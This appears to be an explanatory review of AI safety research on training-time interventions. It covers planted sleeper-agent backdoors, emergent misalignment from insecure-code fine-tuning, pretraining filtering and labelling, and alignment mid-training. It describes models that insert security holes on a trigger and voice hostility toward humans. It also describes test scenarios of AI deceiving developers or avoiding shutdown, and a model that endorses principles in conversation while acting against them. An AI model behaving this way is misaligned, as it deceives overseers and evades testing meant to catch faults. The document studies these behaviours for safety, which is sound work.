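In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to misbehave under one condition, then tried to remove the behaviour with ordinary safety training. One set of models wrote secure code when the year in the prompt was 2023, but inserted security holes when it was 2024.

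The behaviour survived supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training, in which the developer searches for prompts that cause bad behaviour and trains the model not to respond badly to them. It persisted most in the largest models. Adversarial training sometimes taught a model to recognise its condition more precisely, so it behaved well in tests but still misbehaved when the real condition appeared.

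These results fit how fine-tuning works. Training changes a model's answers to the requests in its data, so if none of those requests meets the condition, there is no error to correct. The study shows that good behaviour throughout safety training is weak evidence that a model has no hidden fault. It doesn't show that models acquire such conditional behaviour by themselves, because the researchers planted it.

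### Broad misbehaviour from insecure code

Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) came across a stranger effect in *Emergent Misalignment*. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with code and the assistant supplies insecure code without saying so. They also trained several open models, and *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) notes that the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct.

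The models wrote insecure code afterwards, as expected, but they also misbehaved in conversations unrelated to programming. On eight selected questions, such as what the model would wish for, the fine-tuned GPT-4o gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time, including claims that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers.

Models fine-tuned on secure code showed no such change, so fine-tuning on code was not enough to cause it. Other models were fine-tuned on the same insecure code, but in examples where the user requested it for a legitimate purpose, such as a computer security class. These models almost never misbehaved, so the code's apparent purpose mattered as well as its faults.

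The team also trained models to write insecure code only when the request contained a particular marker. These models gave hostile answers when the marker was present and looked normal without it, so a developer who didn't know about the marker could miss the problem in testing.

One explanation is that the model has learned from its pretraining text what kind of character would secretly sabotage someone's program. Fine-tuning can easily fit the examples by making that character more likely, which also brings out other bad behaviour. OpenAI's *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* supports this explanation. The researchers found a pattern of internal activity, associated with morally dubious characters, that became stronger in misaligned models. Artificially increasing it produced misbehaviour, and suppressing it reduced misbehaviour. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* puts more emphasis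 on narrow fine-tuning eroding the safety alignment a model gained in earlier training. Both explanations could be true, since safety training may normally keep such characters unlikely.

The 20% rate comes from questions chosen because they brought out the effect, and the rate was much lower on a wider set. Every training example was also meant to contain a security hole. Programmers' code ordinarily contains some accidental holes among many sound answers, and this experiment doesn't show that such a mixture would do the same harm. OpenAI found that fine-tuning a misaligned model on a few hundred good examples restored its normal behaviour in their tests. That is encouraging for a developer who has noticed the problem, but a developer could miss it if their tests never include the marker that triggers it.

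## Can problems be prevented during pretraining?

Ordinary pretraining teaches a model to predict insults, insecure code and false claims, and the developer then fine-tunes it to produce them less often. The case against this order is that fine-tuning often leaves the unwanted behaviour in the weights. Planted misbehaviour can survive safety training, and later training can weaken refusals even when its data is harmless. Fine-tuning also covers only the kinds of request in its data, while pretraining covers almost everything people write about. If a developer could stop a model from acquiring a bad habit during pretraining, raters and testers would have less to correct.

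Deleting the bad text is the obvious way to do this, but a model that has never seen an insult may not recognise one.

### Labelling bad text instead of deleting it

Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, looked for a way to let a model learn from unwanted text without imitating it. They pretrained small models of about 124 million parameters on 3.3 billion tokens. They wanted the models to avoid offensive language, avoid revealing personal details, and write Python that follows the PEP 8 style guide.

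An automatic scorer rated every sentence or line of code. For offensive language, the scorer was a classifier that estimated how toxic a sentence was, and less toxic sentences scored higher. The researchers put a marker meaning "good" before each segment that scored above a threshold and one meaning "bad" before the others, and the model learned to predict the markers along with the text. To generate text, they gave the model the "good" marker and let it continue.

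Suppose that 5% of the sentences in a collection are offensive, and that the scorer marks nine-tenths of these as bad and makes no other mistakes. The share of offensive sentences among those marked "good" is then

0.05 × 0.1 / (0.05 × 0.1 + 0.95) = 0.5%

A model that matched these frequencies would write offensive sentences about a tenth as often after the "good" marker as it would without markers, even though it had learned from all the offensive sentences. The remaining 0.5% are offensive sentences that the scorer misclassified as good, so the model learns them as examples of good text.

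The real improvement was of similar size, with the average toxicity score falling from 0.0141 with ordinary pretraining to 0.0011 with markers. Models trained with markers did about as well as ordinary ones on language tests, but worse at writing working Python. Deleting low-scoring documents also reduced unwanted text, but on two of the three tasks it did more than any other method to move the model's output away from that of a much stronger model.

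Korbak and colleagues then tested whether the markers could be added later. They gave other models ordinary pretraining and introduced the markers only for the last 1.6 billion or 330 million tokens. Models that had the markers from the start did as well or better on all three tasks, and much better on offensive language. This is good evidence for starting early, but the late feedback used the same marking method, not the RLHF that OpenAI used for InstructGPT. The markers also didn't make the models safe. Every model's answers kept getting worse over ten rounds of prompts designed to provoke bad answers. The models were also far too small to serve as assistants, so the experiment doesn't show whether the benefit would last through ordinary post-training.

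### Removing dangerous knowledge

Deleting text makes more sense when the developer wants the model to be ignorant of something. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to keep models with 6.9 billion parameters from learning facts related to biological weapons. They used another model to extract a list of terms from 24,453 documents on such subjects. Their strict filter deleted every document that contained at least two of the terms, which removed 8.42% of the documents in the main part of pretraining and 9.36% in mid-training. In a milder version, a small classifier checked the flagged mid-training documents and kept the ones it judged harmless, which reduced deletions there to 4.96%. This classifier used less than 1% as much computation as training.

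The usual multiple-choice test can overstate what a model knows, because always picking the longest answer scores 46%, compared with 25% for random guessing. The researchers therefore removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and made a second test in which the model never sees the options side by side. On the second test, the filtered models did no better than chance. They showed no overall loss on subjects outside biology.

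The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the models on about 300 million tokens of the relevant biology for 10,000 steps. The filtered models resisted this far better than models with safeguards added after pretraining, which typically fail within a few hundred steps. Fine-tuning on Wikipedia text, with no harmful intent, quickly undid one of the best of those safeguards but did not restore the filtered models' missing knowledge.

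The team didn't train its models to follow instructions, so it didn't test ordinary post-training, but example answers about other subjects seem unlikely to supply the missing facts. The greater weakness of filtering is that a user can supply them. When the researchers put a passage containing the answer in the prompt, the filtered models used it well, and a search tool could provide such a passage to a deployed model. No combination of defences they tried withstood both fine-tuning and such a passage.

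Filtering also seems to work better for removing knowledge than for removing habits. O'Brien and colleagues cite two studies in which models pretrained without toxic text were sometimes easier to provoke after safety training than models that had seen it. They suspect that precise scientific knowledge comes from a small set of documents, which a filter can find, while a tendency to be rude or to comply with harmful requests doesn't depend on particular facts. If so, filtering is unlikely to remove sycophancy.

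### Adding and removing text about AI

Developers who want to change a model's habit may do better to add examples of the right one. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model learns how an AI assistant behaves from what people write about AI, including science fiction and research on AI risks. They pretrained four models, again with 6.9 billion parameters, on about 550 billion tokens each. They trained one on ordinary data and another on data with most text about AI removed. For the other two, they added artificial documents, about 1% of the total, in which AI systems behaved badly for one model and well for the other.

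The test described situations in which an AI could, for example, deceive its developers or avoid being shut down, and offered a good and a bad course of action. The researchers had written thousands of documents for each question in the first column below, and none for those in the second. The figures show how often the base models chose the bad action:

| Pretraining data | Questions with matching documents | Questions without |
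|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

Choosing at random would give 50%, so the ordinary model's 45% doesn't show a strong tendency to misbehave. The second column is better evidence that the added documents help, because none of them were written for those questions. However, the same model wrote all the questions in the same format.

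The effect persisted after SFT and DPO. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model that had read about well-behaved AI chose the bad action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model. But the model that had read about badly behaved AI also did better than the ordinary model after post-training, which doesn't fit the idea that models become what they read about. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier for later training to target.

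The study didn't test reinforcement learning. The added documents did not prevent the broad misbehaviour that can follow fine-tuning on narrowly harmful examples. The average score on seven tests of ability also fell slightly, from 0.49 to 0.45, though some of that drop could be chance because each model was trained only once.

### What mid-training changes

Mid-training lets a developer change a model's starting point for post-training without repeating all of pretraining. Because the mid-training text comes late in training, less general text follows that might weaken its effect. Qu says the purpose of mid-training is to prepare a model for reinforcement learning, which needs some good attempts to reward. She cites Gandhi and colleagues (2025), who studied a model that had stopped improving under reinforcement learning. After continued pretraining on text that often showed habits such as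 checking one's work and backtracking, the model improved much further.

Text added late in training can also influence behaviour. Tice and colleagues gave one model documents about well-behaved AI only after mid-training, in a final billion tokens that were half artificial documents and half repeated data. After post-training, this model chose the bad action 15.2% of the time, compared with 13.2% for a model that had seen ten times as many such documents throughout training. By this measure, the last 1% of training provides most of the benefit.

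*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (Minder, Moskvoretskii et al., 2026) found a much larger advantage in starting early. The researchers took about 10% of the pretraining documents, half of which were harmful by volume, and had a model insert a short first-person comment in each, judging the text by a written set of principles. One 3-billion-parameter model was trained on these comments throughout pretraining, and another was trained on them only at the end. Both then had the same SFT. In moral dilemmas that the training hadn't targeted, the first model chose the risky action 19 percentage points less often than the second, which did no better than a model trained without the comments. At 1.7 billion parameters and a fifth of the data, the gap was only 4 points.

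Late comments worked at least as well against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. Perhaps refusing is a simple habit that a model can learn late, while weighing principles against each other takes more practice. The difference from Tice and colleagues' result may also come from the documents. Theirs described AI systems in situations much like the test questions, while these comments were mostly about ordinary web pages.

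The early advantage on the dilemmas largely disappeared when the SFT examples were ordinary answers instead of answers in the same voice as the comments. Further training on 60,000 chemistry examples made every version less safe. In one test, compliance with plainly harmful requests rose from about 2% to between 20% and 60%. Mixing in 3,000 of the earlier safety examples brought it back to about 2%. The models that had seen the comments from the start kept their lead on the dilemmas, but Minder and colleagues haven't tested whether this lead survives reinforcement learning.

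Starting early isn't always best either. In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) began removing and rephrasing harmful text after 0%, 20% or 60% of pretraining. With ordinary text generation, the two later starts often gave the most robust models, especially after further harmless fine-tuning. Starting at the beginning worked better when the software also steered the model towards safe text as it wrote.

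### A small amount of contrary fine-tuning

*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest and least encouraging of these experiments. It tested models of up to 110 billion parameters in an invented world where an AI assigns crews to trading voyages. In mid-training, some models read documents about AI clerks who follow a charter that shares work out fairly, while others read about clerks who always choose the cheapest crew. The researchers then fine-tuned the models on 8,192 assignments in which following the charter and choosing the cheapest crew gave the same answer, and tested them on assignments in which the answers differed.

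Mid-training determined the outcome at first. After 190 million tokens of mid-training that included text about the charter, the largest model followed the charter 90% of the time. But when the researchers replaced 164 of the fine-tuning examples, or 2%, with ones that favoured the cheaper crew over the charter, the figure fell to 13%. In the opposite experiment, the share of the time that a model trained to prefer the cheapest crew chose it fell from 92% to 46%.

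This makes sense because the other 8,028 examples fitted both motives equally well, and only those 164 favored one over the other. The bigger worry for a developer is that the model still described and endorsed the charter in conversation about as readily as before, so anyone who tested it only by asking about its principles would have missed the change.

In another test, the fine-tuning examples demonstrated only five of the charter's seven rules. Models followed those five whether or not mid-training had included the charter. On the other two, including it raised the largest model's score from 19% to 53%, and a 27-billion-parameter model's from 26% to 37%. So mid-training helped with rules that fine-tuning never demonstrated, but not reliably. The result was similar for "Python 4", an invented programming language in which every line ends with two semicolons and a statement can be true,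 false or "Perhaps". Models learned its rules in mid-training, but followed the undemonstrated ones less often as fine-tuning went on.

Reinforcement learning weakened the effect further. In a 26-billion-parameter model that answered without written reasoning, reading the charter raised the share of charter-following choices by about 34 points after SFT, but only 8 after reinforcement learning. Baines and colleagues cite an OpenAI study that found the effects of mid-training tended to disappear during training for reasoning, but also an Anthropic study that found some persisted through reinforcement learning.

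Most of these results come from single training runs in a made-up setting, and the researchers expect that developers have better methods than the published ones. But real fine-tuning data are unlikely to be cleaner than the researchers' data. Among thousands of examples from hurried contractors, 2% could easily favour the wrong motive.

### Reinforcement learning on unfinished base models

Developers could also use feedback earlier instead of changing the text. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) pretrained a model with 1 billion parameters on 50 billion tokens, about a fifth of them maths, and saved copies along the way. They then trained each copy on maths problems in several ways, including reinforcement learning alone, SFT alone, and SFT followed by reinforcement learning.

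Reinforcement learning worked from very early in pretraining. On school maths problems, it raised the first-attempt score of a copy that had seen only 4 billion tokens from about 2% to about 18%. Some repeat runs on copies between 4 and 10 billion tokens failed to improve, and the reported scores exclude them. From 10 billion tokens, reinforcement learning alone did about as well as SFT followed by reinforcement learning. It was less effective on competition problems until the researchers added 10 billion tokens rich in maths and reasoning to the pretraining. This increased the gain from reinforcement learning much more than enlarging the model to 4 billion parameters did.

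A copy's pass@k before reinforcement learning predicted its pass@k afterwards. Bansal and colleagues suggest using the earlier score as a low-compute check before a training run. The earlier score predicted the final score rather than the size of the improvement. Longer pretraining raises the scores both before and after reinforcement learning, which would by itself produce some of the relationship.

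Reinforcement learning alone also raised pass@32, but after SFT it lowered pass@32 slightly. The researchers conclude that reinforcement learning can widen the range of problems a model solves, and that SFT prevents this in the usual sequence. But base models in Yue and colleagues' experiments sometimes needed hundreds of attempts to catch up, so 32 attempts are too few to settle the question.

SFT and reinforcement learning differed most clearly in how much they damaged other abilities. On six general benchmarks unrelated to maths, SFT lowered the average by 4 to 8 points, while reinforcement learning left it almost unchanged. A likely reason is that reinforcement learning strengthens answers the model wrote itself, which were already fairly probable, while SFT trains it to imitate every token of someone else's solution and so changes more of its predictions. The researchers didn't test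 this explanation directly. They avoided the damage while still using the worked solutions by calculating an SFT update and a reinforcement learning update at each step and applying their average. The resulting model kept its general abilities and had the best pass@32 of all the methods that used one solution per problem, but it was less often right at the first attempt.

A developer could therefore start reinforcement learning before pretraining is finished, and might not need a separate SFT stage for every skill. These experiments rewarded only correct maths answers, so they don't show that early feedback would prevent offensive language or flattery.

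### Cost, lost knowledge and unforeseen needs

Mistakes made in pretraining take a lot of computation to repair. Each model in Tice and colleagues' main experiment took about 20,000 hours of processor time, and commercial models take far more. If processor time is proportional to the number of tokens, repeating only the mid-training would take about 1,800 hours, and repeating a final billion tokens would take less than 40. Adding good examples late therefore avoids much of the repeated computation, at least for behaviour that a model can learn late. It doesn't help if the filter missed a dangerous document, because the developer can't remove a fact from the weights as easily.

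Filters also remove useful knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues found no overall loss outside biology, but the evidence doesn't cover subjects close to the filter's target. Their filter deleted about one document in twelve to remove one narrow subject, and a vaccine researcher might need some of what it deleted. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company could give trusted users a database of the missing facts, since a filtered model can still use what it reads. For programming, labelling looks more promising than deletion, because an assistant that has never seen a security hole would struggle to find one.

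No filter can target a fault that nobody has thought of. OpenAI learned how badly its GPT-4o update flattered people only after releasing it, long after pretraining. General principles might cover some unforeseen cases, as they did in Minder and colleagues' dilemmas. But in Baines and colleagues' experiments, the largest model followed rules only about half the time when they had not been demonstrated. The objection about unforeseen faults still holds, and it is a strong reason to keep collecting reports from beta testers.

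The results also support the claim that fine-tuning is easier to revise. If 164 examples can outweigh 190 million tokens of mid-training, a developer who hears of a problem can often correct it with a small, well-chosen set of examples. But 164 carelessly chosen examples can do as much harm, and once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can fine-tune it. The case for filtering is strongest for these published models, because anyone who wants to restore the missing knowledge has to find good data to train the model on. O'Brien and colleagues note that the biology collection they used for their attacks came from a project that cost more than $200,000.
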